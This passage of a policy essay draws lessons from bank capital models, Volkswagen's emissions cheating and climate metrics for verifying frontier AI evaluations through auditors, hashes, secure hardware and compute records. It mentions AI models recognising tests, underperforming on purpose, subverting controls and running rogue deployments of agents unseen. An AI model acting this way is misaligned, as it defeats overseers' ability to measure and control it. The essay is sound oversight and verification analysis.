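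Goodhart's law doesn't predict how a measure will fail, and the right remedy depends on how it fails. Bank capital rules left too much to the banks' own judgement, while Volkswagen built cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. In climate agreements, the unit for adding up greenhouse gases reflects a judgement about how much the distant future matters.

### Banks that estimate their own risks

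A bank pays for its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which is money from shareholders and retained profits. Capital absorbs losses, so regulators require more of it from banks with riskier assets. The international standards come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors. As the Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explains, a bank multiplies the value of each asset by a risk weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. Then

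capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets.

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans with an average risk weight of 50 percent, and €5 billion of capital. Its capital ratio is 10 percent. If it can justify an average weight of 40 percent, the ratio rises to 12.5 percent, although neither the loans nor the capital has changed.

The first Basel standard, of 1988, set one risk weight for each broad class of assets. A loan to a weak company required no more capital than a loan to a strong one, which encouraged banks to make riskier loans at higher interest rates. The next standard, Basel II, therefore let large banks, with their supervisors' approval, use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default and how much of the loan the bank would then lose. Banks knew their borrowers better than regulators did, and more accurate weights would reward careful lending. But banks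 also had an incentive to estimate low, because lower estimates reduced the capital they needed.

A bank can benefit from this without lying. Suppose it has five equally defensible models, and their estimates scatter independently around the true risk with a standard deviation of 15 percent. On average, the lowest estimate will be about 17 percent too low. If the bank adopts that model and reports a capital ratio of 10 percent, its true ratio is about 8.3 percent.

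### The same borrowers, different answers

Outsiders could see that average risk weights varied widely between banks, but they couldn't tell whether the banks had different models or different customers. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) found that differences in the assets explained up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights. To study the rest, the committee gave 32 large banks a common list of governments, banks and companies. Each bank gave estimates only for borrowers to which it was exposed, so that the answers would reflect the models it actually used.

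The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk, but not on how risky each one was. For many government borrowers, the middle half of the banks' estimates of the loss after a default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Such borrowers seldom default, so the banks had few losses to learn from and relied heavily on expert judgement.

The committee then calculated how far each bank's ratio would move from an assumed 10 percent if the bank switched to the median risk weights. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio would stay between 9 and 11 percent, but for the outliers it would move by as much as two percentage points in either direction. The calculation assumes that each bank's results for the listed borrowers were typical of its wider lending to governments, banks and companies. It does not show which banks were wrong, because nobody knew the true risk.

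In December the committee published a second *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* report (2013), on the shares, bonds and other instruments that banks trade. Seventeen banks ran their models on the same hypothetical portfolios. For the broadest portfolio, the implied capital requirement ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. National supervisors multiply the models' results by a safety factor that differs from bank to bank, but giving every bank the same factor left both ends of the range unchanged.

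The committee also recalculated one common estimate of trading losses with three choices held constant, including the length of the data period. This removed about a third of the variation between banks, so rules that fixed only those choices would have left most of it in place. The remaining variation came from the profit and loss histories that each bank had constructed for the same positions.

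The committee did not want to eliminate all variation between banks' models. If every bank used the same model, they might all react to bad news in the same way and make a crisis worse.

### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how much a bank could reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5 percent of what they would be under the regulators' standard weights. Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are €100 billion under the standard weights and €60 billion under its own models. The bank has to use €72.5 billion, so at a required capital ratio of 10 percent it needs €7.25 billion of capital instead of €6 billion. The level of the floor was the last issue the negotiators settled, according to the Bundesbank's *Basel III reform*.

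The committee argued that banks had an incentive to minimise their risk weights and that no model could reliably estimate the risk of borrowers who rarely default. It also wanted to restore confidence in capital ratios, which many people had stopped trusting during the financial crisis. A floor addresses some of these problems without anyone having to show which model is wrong.

Banks object that the floor treats safe lending as if it were risky. If the bank in the example has unusually reliable customers and €60 billion is the correct figure, it must hold about 21 percent more capital than their risk justifies. Once the floor determines the requirement, the bank can also replace a safe loan with a riskier one of the same standard weight without needing more capital. Regulators had introduced internal models to remove this distortion.

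The cost is highest in Europe. In *Basel Committee Finalizes Post-Crisis Capital Reforms* (2017), Debevoise expected the reforms to affect European banks disproportionately. According to Walker's *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (2025), the full floor would add €500 billion to EU banks' risk-weighted assets and raise their risk charges by an average of 8 percent by 2033.

Under the original timetable, the floor was to start at 50 percent in 2022 and reach 72.5 percent in January 2027. Most countries are behind schedule. The EU has applied the Basel III standards, except those for trading risk, since January 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*. The UK's rules take effect in January 2027, but its regulator has delayed the part on internal models for trading risk to see what other countries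 do, as David Bailey of the Bank of England explains in *Basel 3.1*.

In March 2026, US regulators proposed to stop the largest banks from using internal models for credit risk, which would make a floor on those models unnecessary. They would still allow internal models for trading risk, but without the output floor, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) said a final rule was likely later in the year.

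The American decision has reopened the question in Europe. France's banking regulator wants permanent changes to the floor, but supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*). The EU already gives banks temporary relief. Of the options compared in *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026), making that relief permanent would reduce banks' requirements the most by 2033. EU RegCORE expects a banking reform in the first quarter of 2027 (*EU’s State Of The Union 2026*).

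The committee's exercises showed how far the models disagreed, but it is too early to say how well the floor works. Nine years after the committee finished the standard, the largest economies still apply different versions of it, partly because each fears putting its own banks at a disadvantage.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Emissions regulators left carmakers little of the discretion that banks had. In the standard American and European tests, the car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a set pattern of speeds. Every manufacturer had to use the same pattern, and the results were easy to reproduce.

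The tests were also easy to recognise. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. In ordinary driving it switched to settings that released far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Running the controls fully all the time would have used more fuel or cleaning fluid and worn out some parts sooner.

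The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and wanted to show it, so it hired engineers at West Virginia University. In 2013 they put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had passed when the researchers tested them on rollers, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed near or below the limit.

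Hills, traffic and cold weather also raise emissions, so the gap did not prove fraud. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled nearly 500,000 American cars to update their software. The California Air Resources Board tested the repaired cars and found they still exceeded the limit. Volkswagen admitted cheating only in September 2015, after regulators said they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation. The US Environmental Protection Agency then reported emissions of up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software, and the affair has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

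Other manufacturers exploited the laboratory test less blatantly. Some reduced emission controls at temperatures outside a range that included the laboratory's, and argued that this protected the engine. Small adjustments to the test car could also greatly improve its official fuel consumption. The gap between official and actual carbon dioxide emissions of new European cars grew from less than 10 percent in 2001 to about 40 percent by the mid-2010s.

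From September 2017, the EU required new types of car to pass a road test as well. The tester fits portable equipment to the car and drives it for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, countryside and motorways. The weather and traffic vary, so software can't look for one fixed pattern. Later roadside measurements showed that diesel cars approved under the new rules emitted much less than earlier models.

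Regulators paid for this realism with precision. Portable instruments are less accurate than a laboratory, and no two drives are alike, so the EU allowed cars to exceed the laboratory limit on the road:

| Diesel cars, new types approved from | Permitted multiple of the limit | Nitrogen oxides allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg per km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg per km |
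| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg per km |

The limit itself stayed at 80 milligrams. Paris, Brussels and Madrid went to court over the extra allowance, which they saw as a way of weakening the limit. They won in 2018, but a higher court overturned the judgment in 2022, ruling that the cities had no standing to sue. Their objection had some merit, since measurement error alone could hardly justify doubling the permitted emissions. The allowance also gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars.

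AI models that recognise evaluations present much the same problem, except that nobody has to program them to do it.

### One number for several greenhouse gases

Climate agreements have to compare gases that behave very differently. Methane traps far more heat than the same mass of carbon dioxide, but most of it disappears from the air within a couple of decades, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Governments convert each gas into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide with the 100-year global warming potential, or GWP100. For any number of years H,

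The global warming potential (GWP) of a gas is the heat that 1 kg of it traps over H years, divided by the heat that 1 kg of carbon dioxide traps over the same period.

The result depends heavily on H. Methane has a lifetime of about 12 years, so a kilogram of it traps only about a quarter more heat over 100 years than over 20. A kilogram of carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 times as much heat over 100 years as over 20. The ratio of methane's warming to carbon dioxide's therefore falls by about two thirds as H rises from 20 to 100 years.

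The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, has also revised the values several times.

| IPCC assessment | Methane over 20 years | Methane over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 63 | 21 |
| 1995 | 56 | 21 |
| 2001 | 62 | 23 |
| 2007 | 72 | 25 |
| 2013 | 84 | 28 |
| 2021 | 80 to 83 | 27 to 30 |

Scientists learned more about methane's lifetime and its effects on ozone, and the effect of an extra kilogram of carbon dioxide changed as the gas built up in the air. Better science will narrow the remaining uncertainty, but it can't determine whether to look 20 or 100 years ahead. The first IPCC assessment offered its time horizons only as "candidates for discussion", and the fifth acknowledged that there was no scientific argument for 100 years over other choices. Someone worried about warming in the next few decades has reason to prefer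 20 years.

Suppose a country cuts its carbon dioxide emissions from 100 million tonnes to 90 million and its methane emissions from 2 million tonnes to 1 million. With a value of 28 for methane, its total falls by 24 percent. With the 20-year value of 84, it falls by 35 percent. Another measure, the global temperature change potential, is based only on how much warmer the planet is at the end of the 100 years and gives methane a value of about 4. The reduction is then 13 percent, so a country that had promised a 20 percent cut would have broken its promise.

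### The challenge from GWP*

Myles Allen, a physicist at Oxford, and his colleagues objected that GWP100 misrepresents how steady methane emissions affect temperature. If a country emits the same amount of carbon dioxide every year, the gas accumulates and the planet keeps warming, but if it emits methane at a steady rate, the amount in the air soon levels off because old methane breaks down about as quickly as new methane arrives. Steady methane emissions therefore keep the temperature up but add relatively little further warming. GWP100 nevertheless counts each tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

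Their alternative, GWP*, depends mainly on how methane emissions have changed. In one version,

carbon dioxide equivalent = 28 × (4 × methane emissions now − 3.75 × methane emissions 20 years ago).

The table applies it to three countries that each emit a million tonnes of methane today.

| Methane 20 years ago | Equivalent under GWP100 | Equivalent under GWP* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million tonnes | 28 million tonnes | 59.5 million tonnes |
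| 1 million tonnes | 28 million tonnes | 7 million tonnes |
| 1.1 million tonnes | 28 million tonnes | −3.5 million tonnes |

GWP* is the better guide to temperature, but it is harder to defend as a basis for national duties. Joeri Rogelj and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner argued in 2019 that it would be unfair between countries, because a rich country with a large, old cattle herd would have a small emissions total, while a poor country that had just built up its herd would have a large one. The rich country's herd still keeps the planet warmer than it would otherwise be. The dispute is partly about whether past emissions give a country a right to continue them, which a formula for temperature can't settle.

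### Why governments kept the common unit

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries accepted binding limits on their combined emissions of six types of greenhouse gas. They used the IPCC's 1995 GWP100 values until the first limits expired in 2012, even though the IPCC had published newer ones, so no country could gain or lose from a scientific revision partway through. In 2018 the parties to the Paris Agreement again chose GWP100, with values from the IPCC's fifth assessment, and allowed countries to report other measures as well.

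GWP100 gives greenhouse gases a common unit, which lets a country cut whichever gas is cheapest. Replacing it would mean recalculating past totals and targets, and each alternative would predictably favor some countries. Countries with large cattle herds, for example, would gain from a measure that gives steady methane emissions less weight. Governments had little prospect of agreeing on a replacement, and GWP100 was good enough for many of their purposes.

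They could also tolerate its faults because each country reports the tonnes of each gas separately. Critics can recalculate the total with any weights they like, and a government can set separate targets at home. New Zealand did so in 2019, with one target for methane from farming and waste and another for all other gases.

A shared unit still creates bad incentives when money depends on it. The Kyoto Protocol let companies in developing countries earn credits by reducing emissions. Some refrigerant factories produced a waste gas called HFC-23, to which the 1995 assessment gave a warming potential of 11,700. Destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits, worth €117,000 at €10 each, far more than it cost to burn the gas. In 2011, Lambert Schneider found from the factories' records that some had produced more HFC-23 when they could earn credits for destroying it. The EU stopped accepting these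 credits in 2013. A somewhat different warming potential would hardly have helped, because the profit was so large.

### Choosing a remedy for an AI metric

| What went wrong | What helped | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion in the banks' models | Identical portfolios revealed the differences; a floor limits the gain from low estimates | Too much capital for some safe loans, and years of dispute over the floor |
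| Cars that behaved differently in the test | Measurements on the road | Less precise results and a looser limit |
| A value judgement inside the climate unit | A political choice of one set of values, with each gas reported separately | A total that can misrepresent the effect on temperature |

AI developers could adapt the output floor to capability tests. A developer might use its own harness, but the agreement would count its score as at least, say, 90 percent of the score from a common harness. In the Basel Committee's December exercise, the existing floor for one class of complex trades varied more between banks than the model results it was meant to limit, because the banks calculated the floor from their own estimates of default. This suggests that a floor on AI scores would need to be based on a result the developer didn't produce, perhaps one from an outside auditor.

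The weights in a capability index are more like the value of methane. More data may never show which of METR's scales of task difficulty is right, so the parties could choose one, keep it for a fixed period and publish every benchmark score separately. But they would have less room for error than climate negotiators, because a poor value for methane weakens climate policy over decades and governments have time to correct it. If an index gives too little weight to the one ability that makes a model dangerous, the harm could come before the next revision.

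These remedies can also conflict. Developers who distrust one another will want a single harness, a fixed set of tasks and exact limits on time and computing. Volkswagen's software relied on this kind of uniformity to recognise the old emissions tests. Varied tests are harder to recognise but give the parties more to argue about when results differ. An agreement could use a fixed test to compare developers, and varied tests or records of ordinary use to check whether the fixed test still predicts how a model behaves. The parties would have to decide beforehand how large a gap between the two the developer must explain, and what it may not release until it has done so.

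## How an outsider can check a developer's figure

An outside auditor could supply the independent result needed for a floor on AI scores, but only with enough access to the developer's models and records. Suppose a developer reports that its newest model broke into 48 of the 100 practice networks, two short of the threshold. A rival who wants to check this figure would have to answer four questions, each requiring a different kind of access.

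| Question | What an outsider has to see |
|---|---|
| Was the reported model the one tested? | A fingerprint of the tested model, and a full list of the company's models to compare it with |
| Did the tester follow the specification? | The harness, the settings and the logs of every attempt, including discarded ones |
| Is the number right? | The raw results and the scoring program |
| Does the conclusion follow? | The company's argument, the assumptions behind it and the evidence it left out |

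Frontier developers keep many versions of each model, and a weak version's score is a poor guide to the strongest. Someone therefore has to match the tested version to the one in use. The Indian Express reports that the codenames Anthropic gave METR for its unreleased models differ from the ones it uses internally. This protects the company's plans but makes it hard for readers to tell which product, if any, Model 4 later becomes.

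Logs show whether a tester followed the rules, but there may be too many for people to read. Three outside researchers investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Reading a random sample of logs can catch common faults but will probably miss rare ones. If the model had the wrong tools in 2 percent of 5,000 logs, someone who reads 100 at random has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only five logs are faulty, the chance is about 10 percent.

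Checking the arithmetic usually takes the least access. METR did this when it worked out the 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, as Brinsa describes.

An outsider will find it hardest to check whether the developer's conclusion follows, because the answer may depend on facts the developer never mentioned. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, it read an unredacted critique by an internal Anthropic team. METR also asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist of assumptions that METR expected the argument to depend on, but METR could not publish the answers. Partial access can also mislead an honest reviewer. In later work at Anthropic, METR changed its mind several times about what might slow the company's research as it received more detailed information.

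### METR's assessment as a procedure

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined time at about two and a half full-time people, so over 11 weeks the assessment took roughly half a year of one person's work. It went as follows:

1. Anthropic supplied internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute, staff numbers and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. It also shared its own analyses of the acceleration and its forecasts for future models.
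2. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff.
3. METR analysed the data, mostly using AI tokens that Anthropic provided free. It took no payment.
4. The team formed its own conclusions about the risk.
5. Anthropic redacted non-public information from the draft.
6. METR published the report with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

uncutnews.ch, which carries a German translation of the report, sets out the terms. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right and whether the findings depended to any notable extent on what the company removed.

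Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as thezvi notes. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

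Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave two reasons for the redactions in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced: the details were commercially sensitive, and publishing what drives the speed-up would risk handing other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The second reason has some force, since competitors would copy the methods that worked if they knew them. But in an agreement between developers, those competitors also have the greatest need to check the figure.

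Readers can examine METR's method and the part of the trend that is based on published scores. For the rest, they have to trust that Anthropic showed METR everything relevant, and that METR weighed it sensibly and described the missing evidence fairly. METR wrote that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

An equally honest team might have reached a different estimate from METR's using the same files, because much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations. An agreement could allow a second evaluator to read the same evidence independently and publish only its estimate and range. This would show how much the result depends on who reads the files, while disclosing very little about the company's methods.

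### One report on four companies

In November 2025, METR (2025) announced a plan to assess AI companies periodically instead of testing single models, and to combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. The first, the Frontier Risk Report, appeared on 19 May 2026 and covered February and March. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used those models.

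METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR said its access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats of its earlier projects.

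Some of the evidence was stronger than the rest. METR ran benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges itself, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure, so it could vouch for how they were run. For other points it relied on what the companies told it, including their statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. An evaluator would need the training records to confirm such a statement.

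An evaluator can use a report on the whole industry to warn the public that internal AI agents are becoming harder to control. But a developer that holds back a model under an agreed limit wants to know whether a particular rival has done the same, so the evaluator would have to publish a separate result for each company. The companies might then be less willing to share their data.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

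In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and published its results as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other so that the tests would measure the models themselves and not just the filters around them.

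A rival developer is a useful tester because it has the skill to find faults, has little reason to overlook them, and knows exactly how it ran the test. But it depends on the other company to serve the right model, and a test of public models doesn't measure the stronger ones that company may be using internally.

The exercise didn't produce a neutral comparison either. Each company had developed its tests largely by working with its own models, and the scoring involved choices that could favour one side. In OpenAI's test of how often models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. Many of those refusals would count for or against Claude depending on whether a company put more value on caution or usefulness. If the companies had attached a limit to such a score, they would have had to agree before the test on how to count refusals.

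### Embedded evaluators since the September pledges

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Reuters found that, in the talks that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a later Reuters report, says that Anthropic then became more open.

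Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same internal access as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

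Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. METR had less freedom in the assessment of research speed, where Anthropic could remove anything non-public.

METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

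Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits even to METR. The restriction on architecture could matter for monitorability. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR used information about the models' architecture to conclude that the models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Evaluators might have to rely on Anthropic to tell them if a new design made such unwritten reasoning possible.

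OpenAI moved more slowly and offered less. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*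 describe some of the terms of the two organisations' pilots.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Models and records | Internal systems, with the three exceptions above | Agreed models, claims and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
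| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages it | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers who can provide context |
| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions, and a special rule for what staff say | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may also withhold data for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the data are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

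Apollo and Transluce are both allowed to explain how such limits affected their conclusions. This right is valuable, but it works best when refusals are rare. Readers will wonder about a single refusal out of 50 requests, but if a company declines half of them, readers learn only that the evaluators saw half the evidence.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its terms don't allow it to publish results on that model. An agreement on pacing would need this information most. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A rival that wanted to know whether OpenAI's strongest model had crossed a limit would have to rely on that committee to act.

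Several critics think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. thezvi quotes three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, who say the terms would make it easy to hide things. Mother Jones calls the assessments far from independent, though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

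OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027. That may well happen, but so far the critics are right about the promise, because Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the main thing Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to do.

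Even Anthropic's more generous arrangement may be too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*) that six people can't audit a frontier AI company, and that big banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His firm has a commercial interest in security work, but he is probably right about a full audit. Checking one agreed metric is a much smaller job, and six people could plausibly rerun a fixed test and read a sample of its logs if they didn't also have to review everything else in the company.

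### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The White House Accord requires each signatory to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and OpenAI says its embedded assessments support that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to approve them. It could also accept a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and readers might still take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

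Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so rules that require accreditation would bring her firm business. The audit firm A-LIGN has a similar interest. Its Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The firms' interests are a reason for caution about requiring accreditation, though they don't refute the argument. Accreditation would suit established audit firms better than small research groups like METR, which may know more about testing models.

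The Accord lets the company choose its auditor, and commercial auditors will normally want the company to pay them. Good evidence from environmental auditing indicates that this combination distorts results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, plants hired and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

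For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. The researchers later added a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

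AI developers could copy most of this. Each signatory would pay into a common fund, and a standards body such as the planned SAFA would assign auditors at random from an approved list and have a second team repeat part of the work. Random assignment would be the difficult part, because few groups can test a frontier model well and some of them already work closely with one developer. Goodfire is an extreme case, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for over $5 billion.

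METR avoids the conflict of interest that Duflo and her colleagues studied by taking no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it still depends on them for access. Anthropic's announcement says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. An agreement could make evaluators less dependent by fixing the length of their appointments in advance and letting a developer remove an evaluator only if the other signatories consent.

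Another approach is to regulate the auditors through state law. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require anyone who audits an AI system under state law to enrol with a state agency first. The auditor would have to give the audited company a report, and people could report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. A public register would help outsiders find out who carried out an audit, though it wouldn't settle which test the auditor should run.

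### Fingerprints of models and tests

Some of the trust that outsiders now place in people could move to mathematics and hardware. The simplest aid is a cryptographic commitment, which uses the kind of hash already described for waiting periods. To commit to a model and a test:

1. The developer calculates the hash of the model's weights and files it with an auditor. The weights stay secret.
2. The tester adds a random secret number to each question, so that nobody can find the question by guessing, and publishes the hashes of the results.
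3. The tester runs the test.
4. Afterwards, the tester reveals a random sample of the questions with their secret numbers. Anyone can calculate the hashes again and compare.
5. An embedded evaluator calculates the hash of the model in use and compares it with the one on file.

If the hashes match, the files haven't changed, so the developer can't have replaced the model, and the tester can't have removed awkward questions after seeing the score. But the hashes don't show that this model produced this score, that the questions were good, or that the developer has no stronger model elsewhere.

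Hashing is an old technique and takes little computation. At a billion bytes a second, hashing a model of a trillion bytes takes about 17 minutes. The main drawback is that harmless changes, such as compressing the weights to make the model run faster, also produce a new hash. A developer that serves a compressed version would have to file that version too and have the tester confirm that it scores about the same.

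A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a model with a particular hash gave a particular output, without revealing the weights. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports producing such a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes a run, a test with 1,000 short questions would take over ten days on one machine. Proofs would take longer for frontier models, which are much larger, and for long agent tasks, in which a model runs thousands of times. For now, these proofs are better suited to spot checks than to whole evaluations.

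### Tests inside secure hardware

Secure hardware is faster. Some processors, including Nvidia's recent AI chips, can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A test would work like this:

1. The parties agree on a program that contains the harness and the scoring rules, and each of them inspects it.
2. The chip loads the program and signs a statement of exactly which program it is running, using a secret key from the manufacturer.
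3. The developer and the tester check the statement. The developer then sends in its encrypted weights and the tester its encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test. It releases only the score and the hashes of the weights and questions, all under the chip's signature.
5. Any other party can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

This would answer the first three questions, because the signature ties the score to a known model and a known procedure. The evaluation runs without showing the developer the test questions or the tester the weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. Testing a frontier model on tasks that take days and need other software or the internet would be much harder, because anything outside the protected area can be tampered with.

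The scheme also relies on the chip's key staying secret. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract the signing keys of current Intel and AMD systems, and could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the developer under test would usually have because it would own the building. The parties could run the test at a neutral site with guards and cameras, if developers were willing to send their most valuable weights there, even in encrypted form.

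Secure hardware can't stop a model from recognising the test or underperforming on purpose. It would sign the resulting score like any other.

### Records of computing use

A developer could submit one model to every test and train a stronger one in secret. Records of computing use address this problem. Shavit (2023) described a scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after an earlier language model:

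1. The chips' built-in software occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in their memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, with its data, code and intermediate versions.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and ask the developer to show which run their fingerprints came from.
4. The inspectors repeat short stretches of that run and compare the results.

A match is good evidence that the declared run took place on those chips, and unexplained fingerprints suggest an undeclared run. Inspectors have to allow for small differences, because large training runs rarely repeat exactly. They also need to know where all the chips are, because a developer could train a secret model on chips it never declared.

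A small gap in the records can hide a large training run. If 100,000 chips each perform 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, they complete about 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> in a month. Records that account for 95 percent of that leave room for a run of 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the training threshold in Anthropic's legislative proposal. Reinforcement learning makes the records harder to interpret, because the model spends much of the run generating answers, as it does when it serves customers.

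Shavit offered only a design, and it would require chipmakers to change their software. Even complete records wouldn't measure capability, but an evaluator could learn from them that there is another model to test.

Developers could begin with hashes, which require no new hardware and reveal nothing useful to a competitor. Anthropic, for example, could have filed a hash for each of the unreleased models it showed to METR under a codename. If it later released one of those models with the same weights, METR could confirm the match. If Anthropic trained a model further before release, it would also have to file hashes for the later versions and record how each version was made from the previous one.

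## Sharing safety data between competitors

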